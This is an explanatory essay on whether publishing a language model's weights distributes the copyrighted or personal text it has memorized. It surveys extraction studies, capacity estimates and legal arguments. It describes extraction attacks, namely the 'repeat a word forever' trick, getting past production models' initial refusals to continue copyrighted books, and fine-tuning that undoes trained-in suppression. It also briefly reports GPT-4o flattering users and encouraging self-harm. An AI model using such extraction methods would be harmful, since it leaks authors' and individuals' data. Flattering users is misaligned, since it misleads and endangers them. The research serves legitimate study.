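# Does releasing a model's weights distribute what the model has memorized?

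## Weights, memorization and the three ways of offering a model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Developers train such models on vast collections of text and images, much of it copyrighted and some of it about private individuals. Researchers have extracted some of that material from the finished models, occasionally in long verbatim stretches. This raises the question of whether a developer who publishes the weights also publishes the material. Most of the dispute so far has been in copyright law, but the same question arises for personal data and dangerous information.

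### How weights produce text

A language model is a neural network, a program in which many simple computing units are arranged in layers and pass numbers from one layer to the next. A weight, which many writers call a parameter, is the strength of one connection between two units. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, software runs the network on an example, checks the output for mistakes and adjusts the weights to make the mistake smaller. For a language model, the correct output is whatever came next in the text. After billions or trillions of examples, the developer stops training and the weights stay fixed.

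Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), a computer scientist and a law professor, write this step in *The Files Are in the Computer* as a function from V^j to P(V), where V is the vocabulary, j the number of tokens so far and P(V) a set of probabilities over the vocabulary. A separate sampling procedure then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. In their example, a model whose training data included many fairy tales might give "time" a probability of 95% after "once upon a". The other 5% goes to the rest of the vocabulary, including "midnight", because Poe's "The Raven" opens with "once upon a midnight dreary".

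Whoever runs the model can also sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw, using a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them all to add up to one. Suppose "midnight" had all of the remaining 5%. A temperature of 0.5 would raise "time" to about 99.7%, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to about 81%. The weights are the same in both cases, so two people with the same file can see quite different behaviour.

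The probability that the model produces a whole passage is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. If a passage has fifty tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the product is about 60%. At 95% each it is about 8%, and at 50% each it is roughly one in a quadrillion. A model can therefore regularly reproduce a long passage only if nearly every token is close to certain, which hardly ever happens with distinctive prose unless the passage was in the training data. When the prompt is the opening of the passage, the product over the remaining tokens is the passage's extraction probability.

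Developers usually train in stages. Pre-training on the big collection takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose, such as medical images, or examples of helpful answers, which turn a base model into a chatbot. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it requires either the weights file or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service. It can make memorized text harder to reach, because a chatbot tends to answer a prompt rather than continue it. It can also make memorized text easier to reach. *On Memorization*, a post from the nonprofit Authors Alliance, describes a study in which fine-tuning on one writer's novels led models to reproduce long passages from many other writers' books.

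### Memorization, and what it is not

Cooper and Grimmelmann define four terms that people often run together.

- **Memorization**: it is possible to reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a particular piece of training data.
- **Reconstruction**: getting that copy out by any means whatever, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- **Regurgitation**: the model generates the copy as its output, whether or not the user wanted it.
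- **Extraction**: a user deliberately prompts the model into generating the copy, and succeeds.

Every extraction is thus also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation shows that the model has memorized something. But a model may also have memorized text that no one has found a way to get out. In late 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it straight from the training data. When the word was "book", the output included a nearly exact copy of a biography of the fantasy novelist Holly Black. OpenAI soon changed its system to resist the trick. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the biography had been in the model all along, and that the researchers had only found a way to get at it. By the same reasoning, changing the system around the model does not remove the biography from the weights.

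They compare this with Google Books. Google holds scans of complete books, including the one page in ten that it never shows to searchers. It shows the other pages only in snippets of an eighth of a page.

A match between a model's output and its training data is evidence of memorization only if neither chance nor the prompt can explain it. The standard example comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a grainy but unmistakable duplicate of a photograph of her from its training set. Countless other pictures would have suited the prompt, so Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, rules out chance and concludes that the model must have stored the photograph somewhere. Carlini worked on the experiment and is otherwise reluctant to let lawyers draw conclusions from it. In other cases, the prompt itself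 supplies the matching text. Cooper and Grimmelmann had ChatGPT repeat the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series, and then a parody about spices that they had written themselves. It repeated both equally well, so the test was no evidence that the model had memorized the monologue.

Most of what a model picks up in training is not memorization in this sense. Another image generator produced pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town. No film contains such a scene, so the model must have combined what it had learned about Vader and about bicycle accidents from separate images. The pictures may still raise a copyright problem over the character. A language model can likewise learn a fact, such as when a war ended, or a novelist's style without anyone being able to get the original sentences back.

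AI companies have relied on this difference in court. Anthropic, for example, has argued that its model Claude stores statistical correlations and not the texts it was trained on. The problem, according to Cooper and Grimmelmann, is that a correlation can be as general or as specific as one likes. One statistical pattern is that cats have whiskers of a certain length, and another is that "regarded" comes after "widely" in the first sentence of one Douglas Adams novel. A model that learns enough patterns of the second kind contains the novel. Memorization is therefore one end of a scale, and researchers have to choose a cut-off. For text, a common one is an exact match of fifty tokens, about 25 words. That works better for books than for privacy, where a single phone number may be all that matters.

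### Who holds the file

A model is one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window and other software. That software can include an output filter, which checks what the model generates and blocks some of it before the user sees it. How effective this filter can be depends on who has the weights.

| | Who holds the weights | Who can filter outputs | Who can withdraw the model |
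|---|---|---|---|
| API display | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted inference | The operator of the servers, often not the developer | The operator | The operator, but only its own service |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the file | Each downloader, who can also leave the filter out | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |

Under API display, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send prompts and get outputs back through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that this lets the developer track users and watch for risky behaviour. The developer can also reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but went back to the previous version after outside testers found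 that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse that release.

Hosted inference exists largely because large models are expensive to run. A person may be free to download the weights but unable to use them without computing infrastructure, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate part of access. So companies download the weights, run the model, and sell the outputs to customers who never receive the weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 such providers in late 2025 and found that 24 served at least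 one DeepSeek model. The providers differed in speed, price and what the study calls "safety wrappers", so each provider, rather than DeepSeek, made the decision about filtering.

A provider's decisions bind only its own customers. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) followed the market for six open models over 43 days and saw providers drop out. They also built software that sends a customer's requests to the cheapest provider that is good enough at the time. If one provider withdraws a model, a customer using this software is only slightly inconvenienced. The same would presumably be true if one provider applied a filter that the next did not.

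The same weights can reach people in more than one of these ways. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which ran Stable Diffusion behind a website called DreamStudio and also offered the model for download. Any filter on the website would have had no effect on the downloaded file.

A developer that releases a model's weights can supply a filter with them, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial for users to disable. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete its copy of a model. This deters casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it does not remove copies that people have stored or uploaded elsewhere. Most developers that release weights do not release the training data, though there are exceptions, such as the language model BLOOM. When they withhold the data, any training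 texts the public gets from the release come through the weights.

### From reconstruction to distribution

The claim that releasing weights distributes what the model has memorized rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Someone can reconstruct some work X from the weights.
2. An object from which someone can so reconstruct X contains X.
3. Whoever gives the public an object containing X distributes X.
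4. Open-weight release gives the public the weights.

Therefore, open-weight release distributes every X that the model has memorized.

Cooper and Grimmelmann defend something close to the middle of this argument for United States law. They argue that a model is a "copy" of each work it has memorized, much as a disk drive is a copy of a film stored on it, and that if this copy infringes, anyone who copies the model infringes too. They recognize that the copy might not infringe, because the work could be in the public domain, like their example of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, its owner could have granted a licence, or a court could excuse the copying as fair use. So the conclusion that releasing the weights distributes memorized works does not by itself show that the distribution is unlawful.

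The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The fourth is true by definition, though it would be false of API display, where the public gets only outputs. Experiments can settle the first, but only for one model and one work at a time. The remaining disputes are about the words "contains" and "distributes". A PDF shows its text every time someone opens it, while a model may need the right prompt and a thousand attempts, so one can dispute whether both contain the text in the same sense. German and British courts have already ruled on whether a model is a copy. As for "distributes", most people who download a model have no interest in the novels it may have memorized and no list of them. One could hold that this makes no difference, since a book is still distributed to a buyer who never opens it, or that distributing a work requires offering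 it to people as that work.

The conclusion is also limited to what the model has memorized, which is far less than everything it was trained on. A former head of Stability AI described Stable Diffusion as 100,000 gigabytes of images squeezed into a two-gigabyte file, which is too small to hold faithful copies of them all. Researchers estimated that GPT-J, an older language model, memorized at least 1% of its training data, a figure that Cooper and Grimmelmann regard as a considerable underestimate. A novelist who learns that her book was in the training data therefore cannot tell from that alone whether releasing the weights distributed it. Someone would have to test that model for that book, and only a positive result would be conclusive, because no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized a text it was trained on.

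## How much training text can be got out of a model

The argument's first premise is that a work can be reconstructed from a model's weights. Whether that is true depends on the model and the work. Researchers used to report mostly averages over a whole training collection, which are of little use to the author of one book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether a single book can be extracted from a single model, and ran it on 200 books and 14 open-weight models.

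### Testing one book

The test goes through a book from beginning to end:

1. Take a stretch of 100 tokens. The first 50 are the prompt, and the other 50 are the target.
2. Run the model on the stretch and read off the probability it gives to each correct target token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it.
3. Multiply the 50 probabilities to get the target's extraction probability.
4. Move ten characters along the book and start again.

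Covering *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters, takes about 27,000 overlapping tests. Each test runs the model once over a stretch of the book, which gives all 50 probabilities without generating any text. The tester needs to see those probabilities, which is easy with downloaded weights but usually impossible through a company's API.

Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 98%. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so repeating the prompt will produce the exact passage roughly every third time. At 90% per token, the chance is about 0.5%, or one success per 194 attempts on average. At 50%, it practically never happens. Meta's Llama 1 30B had an extraction probability of 35% for one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*.

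The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, or an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted passage.

To test whether a model could reach 0.1% on a book it had never seen just by being good at English, the researchers tried Llama 3.1 on novels published in 2025, after its training had ended. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the model could complete the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Among the other passages, which numbered about 62,000, the likeliest had around a one in ten quadrillion chance of being reproduced. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete only famous texts that Coates quotes, such as verses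 from the King James Bible.

The length of the target matters a great deal, because a model may complete a short one by guessing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of passages from Wikipedia entries, some in its training data and some written later. When the target was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.5% of the passages it had trained on, but also about 1.8% of the later ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions might therefore be guesses. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that was in fact in the training data.

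### What the open-weight models had memorized

All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books on which Meta trained its Llama models. The table shows how much of two of them, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, the researchers could extract at three levels of probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over the use of his books.

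| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

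All three models had been trained on both books. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce about 96% of *Harry Potter* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, apart from an editor's foreword and an appendix. For 54% of the *1984* file, four attempts per passage would be enough, on average, to reproduce the text.

Most of the 200 books are much closer to *Sandman Slim*. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized more than any other model in the study, most had a coverage below 2%. The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, even though it had memorized the whole of *1984*. The researchers drew half of the 200 books at random and picked the rest, including bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the 200 are not a fair sample of the collection.

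A book that can be extracted in 50-token pieces cannot necessarily be extracted whole. Extracting each piece requires supplying the 50 tokens before it, so the user must already have about half of the text. For *Harry Potter*, however, the researchers started with only the opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They had Llama 3.1 70B continue from there, fed its output back to it, and added the next chapter heading whenever the output stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in details such as spacing and italics. The researchers call this an extreme case, and most of the other books they tested would not be reproduced this way. But people downloaded this model from Hugging Face about 105,000 times in May 2025 alone, and the book can be recovered from the weights in each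 download.

### Why extraction gives a lower bound

A successful extraction shows that the text is in the weights, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a different prompt might have worked. Prompts of 50 tokens could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, while prompts of 800 tokens could extract nearly 80%. Longer prompts hardly increased the share for some other books, and for the 2025 novel it stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice.

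Counting only exact matches also misses passages that a model reproduces almost word for word. If 49 tokens have a probability of 99% each and the last has 1%, the product is only 0.6%, although a reader might barely notice the change. For example, the Books3 edition of *Harry Potter* has "Mum" where Llama 3.1 70B sometimes wrote "Mom". *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the close variants its search could find. This raised the extractable share of Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%, and some passages went from a probability of zero to more than 85%. The search follows the most likely continuations in parallel and takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts, so extracting a passage with a probability of 0.1% doesn't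 always take a thousand tries.

The 0.1% threshold is far stricter than necessary. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues looked for the lowest probability that is still evidence of memorization. They paired each of four books with a newer book by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. After removing quotations from older works, such as the lines of "The Raven" in the new *Hunger Games* novel, they set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave any passage of the newer book. The author's style or predictable English could not explain a higher probability for a passage of the older book. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

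By that standard, the model has memorized 31.3% of Coates's book, 53.3% of the first *Hunger Games* novel and 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. It has memorized practically nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of producing it. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word, or 18.7% with small deviations.

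So more than half of that novel is memorized in a statistical sense, yet nobody could get that half out by repeated prompting. The first premise might still hold for it under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of reconstruction, which is broad enough to include methods nobody has invented yet. But a passage just above the threshold has an average probability of only about 38% per token, which is remarkably high for distinctive prose but still means the model would go wrong within a few words. If "someone can reconstruct" means that someone could do it now, at a reasonable cost, the smaller figures are the relevant ones.

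### Models behind an interface

Models whose weights are not public also memorize training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract 13 books from four commercial systems in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied a short piece of text from the beginning of each book and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly word for word and came in the right order.

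| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, share of the book | 95.8% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| *Harry Potter*, longest passage | 6,658 words | 821 words | 9,070 words | 6,337 words |
| *Frankenstein*, longest passage | 8,732 words | 474 words | 448 words | 275 words |
| *The Hobbit*, longest passage | 8,835 words | 205 words | 571 words | 1,816 words |
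| *A Game of Thrones*, longest passage | 1,091 words | none | 138 words | 836 words |

Claude reproduced more than 94% of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32% of three other books. *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* are out of copyright in the United States. Most attempts to extract the books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. Nothing was recovered from any of the four systems for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, or for a novel published after their training.

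These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between them. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words of *Harry Potter* and then refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4% reflects the refusal and may be weak evidence of what is in its weights. Extraction was an expensive way to get the novel from Claude, at about $120 for a nearly complete copy, but getting three quarters of it from Gemini cost only $2.44.

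Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning can restore both open-weight and commercial models' recall of books after their developers have trained them not to reproduce those books. How much recall it restores is disputed. They report that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but this figure counts every match of five words or more, pooled from a hundred outputs for each excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words can match by coincidence, since the usual minimum is 50 tokens, a far longer passage, and that the prompts may have supplied some of the matching words.

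The current version of the paper by Liu and colleagues adds the breakdown by match length that Cooper had found missing, and it largely supports his objection. When the fine-tuning data came from a different author than the test book, average coverage was 48.5%, but matches of more than 50 words made up only 5.6% of that coverage, or roughly 3% of the average book. Some books were exceptions, especially Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where such matches covered 69% of the text in GPT-4o. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring back memorized text. Some open-weight models don't need fine-tuning for this. Meta, for example, also published the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had no later training to suppress recall.

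### How much fits into the weights

Like Stable Diffusion, a language model is too small to hold all its training data, and researchers have measured roughly how much it can hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings of tokens. Nothing in a random string follows from anything else, so a model that predicts it better than chance can only have stored it. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and therefore carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, which makes 704 bits for a string of 64 tokens. The amount a model has stored is the total information in the strings minus the information still needed to specify them with the model's help:

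stored bits = H(strings) − H(strings | model)

The researchers trained each model on more and more strings until the amount it memorized stopped growing. A model with 6.9 million parameters memorized at most about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. The limit was around 3.6 bits per parameter across all model sizes.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold 252 billion bits, or about 31.5 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is some 60 terabytes of text, about 1,900 times as much as would fit. Even if the text could be losslessly compressed to a tenth of its size, the weights could hold only about 0.5% of it, so a model like this cannot store everything it was trained on.

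The calculation is rough. The largest models that Morris and colleagues used for their estimate had 20 million parameters, so applying it to 70 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 3,500. Estimates also vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in earlier work at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 with a similar test on very small models. A lower figure makes it even clearer that the model cannot hold all of its training text.

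But these figures don't show whether a model has memorized a particular book. The first *Harry Potter* has a little over 100,000 tokens, or about 0.4 megabytes of text. About 75,000 books of that length would fit into 31.5 gigabytes without compression, and about 16,000 would fit at 0.78 bits per parameter. A model uses much of its capacity for other things, such as grammar and facts, but one novel takes up so little space that the model's size can never rule out that it has memorized the book.

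### Why some books and not others

If a 70-billion-parameter model spread its capacity evenly over 15 trillion tokens, each token would get about 0.017 bits, and nobody could reconstruct any of the text. Models can memorize text on the scale of *Harry Potter* only because they store some texts much more thoroughly than others.

Duplication is the best-supported explanation. Each time a passage appears in training, the software adjusts the weights so that the model predicts it a little better, and a passage that appears hundreds of times gets hundreds of adjustments. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that the seven largest models, from four different developers, had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*. Both contain famous lines that many websites quote. A model can memorize such lines without training on the novel, so extracting them does not prove that the developer used the book.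 As further evidence for duplication, Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between a book's popularity, measured by its number of ratings on the website Goodreads, and its coverage, although Cooper disputes this coverage measure.

Morris and colleagues trained models on web text from which they had carefully removed all duplicates. Once the collection was large enough, the models completed passages from it hardly more often than passages they had never seen. The researchers concluded that every successful extraction in such a case is due to generalization, meaning that the model has learned patterns from which the passage follows. They also argue that getting a model to produce a text does not prove that it has memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen passages in such studies may have near-duplicates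 in the training data, and that a comparison with text that is truly unseen can distinguish memorization from generalization. The disagreement matters little for *Harry Potter*, because a model could not produce 300 pages of one particular novel from general patterns of English, and the book is among the most heavily duplicated texts.

Larger models also tend to memorize more, since they have more capacity for individual passages. Llama 3.1 8B memorized much less of *We Were Eight Years in Power* than the 70B version did. This pattern doesn't hold for every book. At the 50% level, Pythia 12B covered slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did. Models of about the same size can also differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Developers' choices, such as how thoroughly they remove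 duplicates from the training data, probably account for part of this difference, but nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek knows exactly what their training data contained.

Every model in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to the open-weight models of 2026. Each generation of Meta's Llama typically memorized more of a given book than earlier models of similar size, but a developer that removed duplicates from its training data more carefully may have reversed that trend.

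## When an encoded file contains a work

You can reconstruct the text of some books from a model's weights. The argument's second premise is that any object from which you can reconstruct a work contains that work. Taken literally, this is too broad. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over its articles, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that it could just as well sue the toothpick company, because if you measure a toothpick precisely enough, convert the length into binary and translate that into English, you can find any article you like. As Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, the article comes entirely from the measuring and translating. So the premise needs a qualification that excludes toothpicks, but it is less clear whether a sensible qualification would also exclude models.

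### Where the information is

Recovering a work from an encoded file requires the file, a decoder that turns it into something people can read or hear, and a request that specifies what the decoder should produce. The information that distinguishes the work from others can be in any of the three.

A ZIP file of a novel contains the whole novel. The bytes look like noise, but any unzipping program restores every character. The same program opens every other ZIP file, and the user's request is only to open the file, so the text must come from the file itself. A JPEG or MP3 file is similar, except that the encoder has discarded details that people hardly see or hear. The decoder can't restore them, so the file contains only an approximation of a particular photograph or song.

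An encrypted file is harder to classify because the same file can be readable or unreadable, depending on who has the key. Modern encryption often uses a 256-bit key, which is as much data as 32 characters of text. Anyone with the key can open the file as easily as a ZIP file, but nobody else can recover anything, because no computer could try all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) write that an encrypted PDF is arguably not a copy if no one holds the key, even though it has exactly as much information as the unencrypted version.

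A song can also be encoded using a file of random bits of the same length, by flipping each bit of the song wherever the random file has a 1. Flipping the same bits of the encoded file gives back the song. Each file alone is noise, and no amount of computing could recover the song from it, because either file could be paired with a different file to produce any other song of that length. So only the two files together contain the song. Unlike the 256-bit key, the missing file is as long as the song.

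DeCSS is a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. In 2001, after a US court had barred a hacker magazine from posting it, Phil Carmody found a prime number, well over a thousand digits long, that is also a compressed file of the program's source code. Anyone who writes the number in binary and unzips it gets DeCSS. Unzipping software ignores extra bytes at the end of a file, so Carmody could vary them until the result was prime. Every computer file can be written as a number and still contain a work, so the fact that weights are numbers doesn't prevent them from containing one. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that a printout of a model's weights could fill a research library without showing a recognizable picture, but a printout of the bytes in a PNG file wouldn't show one either.

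The digits of pi are the opposite case. Suppose they contain every finite string of digits, including *Hamlet* converted into digits. To find the play, a reader needs to know where it starts. A given string of n digits typically first appears around position 10ⁿ, a number that itself has about n digits. Writing down the position therefore takes about as many digits as the play, and anyone who supplies it has in effect supplied *Hamlet*.

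In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) similarly argue that Microsoft Word has every letter needed for the *Harry Potter* books, but produces the books only if someone types them in. (Lemley is a law professor who has represented Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic in copyright cases.) Cooper and Grimmelmann's simplest example is a "model" that repeats its prompt. It can output any text but has memorized nothing.

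### A test based on description length

These cases suggest a test: an object contains a work to the extent that it shortens the description still needed to produce the work. As a formula, the amount of a work X in an object O is

L(X) − L(X | O)

where L(X) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces X, and L(X | O) is the length of the shortest program that produces X when it can also read O. The result is close to zero for a toothpick and close to L(X) for a ZIP file. Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit.

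Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, proposed a measure of this kind for a different purpose, deciding whether one work copies another. Each side in a lawsuit would submit a program that produces the disputed work, but only the plaintiff's program could use the original. The court would compare the programs by length plus the logarithm of running time, which is |M| + log t for a program M that runs for t steps. The running-time term keeps either side from winning with a tiny program that tries every possible text. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider the measure interesting in theory but infeasible in practice. For the present question, rough estimates are often enough because the differences are so large.

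By this test, an encrypted file of a song contains practically the whole song, even if everyone has lost the key. Supplying the key adds 256 bits to the song's description. Searching for the key instead takes up to 2²⁵⁶ steps, but the test counts only the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is also 256. Either way, the file reduces the description from millions of bits to a few hundred. One can defend this result, since a safe still contains a painting after its owner has forgotten the combination, but it is awkward that a file can count as containing a work that nobody will ever get out of it.

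The test also needs a fair baseline. A table of letter frequencies shortens the description of every English book, from eight bits per character to a little over four, by allowing shorter codes for common letters, but it doesn't contain those books. A language model predicts text much better than such a table, and it shortens the description even of novels written after its training. The test must therefore compare the model with an equally capable one that has never seen the work, and count only the additional saving.

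If a language model gives a passage an extraction probability of p, about log₂(1/p) bits in addition to the model are enough to describe the passage. The table applies this to 50-token passages. Its range for unseen books comes from Lemley and Cooper.

| Passage of 50 tokens | Probability | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written out without a model, from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens | – | 850 |
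| Likeliest passages in books the model had never seen | 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶ | 90 to 53 |
| Takes 100,000 attempts on average | 0.001% | 17 |
| Takes 1,000 attempts on average | 0.1% | 10 |
| Appears every second time | 50% | 1 |

### A novel and a song

Ordinary software can compress the text of the first *Harry Potter* novel to roughly a million bits. With the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers needed only the opening 14 characters, or 112 bits, and some of the chapter headings. All 16 of the later headings, at about 30 characters each, would add about 4,000 bits. The computation takes about 10¹⁷ steps, so the running time adds fewer than 60 bits. The total is under 5,000 bits, or less than half a percent of the compressed text's size. A perfect copy would also need a list of corrections.

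A strong model not trained on the book might need perhaps 300,000 bits, so general skill at English explains only part of the saving. The decoder didn't supply the text either, because the researchers used beam search, which looks for likely continuations in the same way for any book and involves no randomness. Lemley and Cooper report that the same prompt gave the same output on all the hardware they tried. In this case, the weights are much closer to a ZIP file of the book than to a word processor.

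By contrast, when Lemley and Cooper gave the same model the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it continued with a different story. The narrator introduced himself as James Stark, known as Sandman Slim, although neither name was in the prompt. The weights evidently contain some facts about the book, but someone who wanted the text would still have to supply nearly all of it.

Suppose a user enters the complete lyrics of a well-known song into a music generator, produces 176 versions and finds that one has the original melody. The lyrics in the output are not evidence that the model contains them, since it could have copied them from the prompt.

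But the user did not supply the melody. Suppose the chorus has 60 notes and even someone who knows the conventions of pop music needs two bits on average to specify each one. The melody then takes 120 bits. By choosing one of 176 versions, the user contributed at most log₂ 176, or about 7.5 bits. The lyrics add a little, because their syllable count and stresses limit the possible rhythms, but they hardly constrain the pitch. Most of the 120 bits must therefore have come from the model. Chance can't explain them, because 176 random attempts would almost certainly miss one particular melody out of 2¹²⁰.

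The conclusion would be different for a very short match. Four notes at two bits each take only 8 bits, so 176 random attempts would have about an even chance of producing them. The length of the matching melody therefore matters much more than whether the user needed one attempt or 176.

### Does the prompt supply the work?

According to Haviv and colleagues, memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for copying in the legal sense. They consider it unnecessary because an image generator can draw a recognizable Super Mario in a new scene without reproducing any training image. It is insufficient, in their view, because the methods researchers use to extract text rely on prior knowledge of the content. A PDF reader can open any PDF, whatever it contains, but the people who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* used prompts from the book. The photo agency Getty Images got Stable Diffusion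 to reproduce its watermark by imitating the exact wording of its own captions.

They also draw a comparison with brain scans. Researchers have reconstructed pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them, but this doesn't show that the brain contains copies of the pictures. The reconstruction software has been trained on natural images and fills in whatever the scan leaves out.

Lemley and Cooper reply that nothing corresponds to this software when someone extracts text from a language model, because the model under study generates the text itself. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that a successful extraction is informative because most attempts would fail. No prompt could get a genuine photograph of Abraham Lincoln riding a seahorse in space out of a model trained only on paintings of landmarks, though one could if the prompt supplied all the content, as in the toothpick example.

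How far the objection succeeds depends on how much of the work is in the prompt. It has force against the fine-tuning study by Liu and colleagues, whose prompts were plot summaries about half as long as the excerpts they were meant to elicit, with the events in the same order. Such summaries supply much of the content and, as Cooper notes, often include exact phrases from the book. The objection also has some force when researchers extract a book in 50-token pieces, because they supply about half of the text themselves. It has almost no force against a prompt of 14 characters. Haviv and colleagues call for a theory of extraction methods that resemble "an oblivious PDF reader", and the *Harry Potter* experiment comes close to using such a method. Haviv and colleagues also accept that some models contain copies, such as the nearest-neighbour algorithm, which keeps all of its training data because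 it classifies new items by comparing them with that data.

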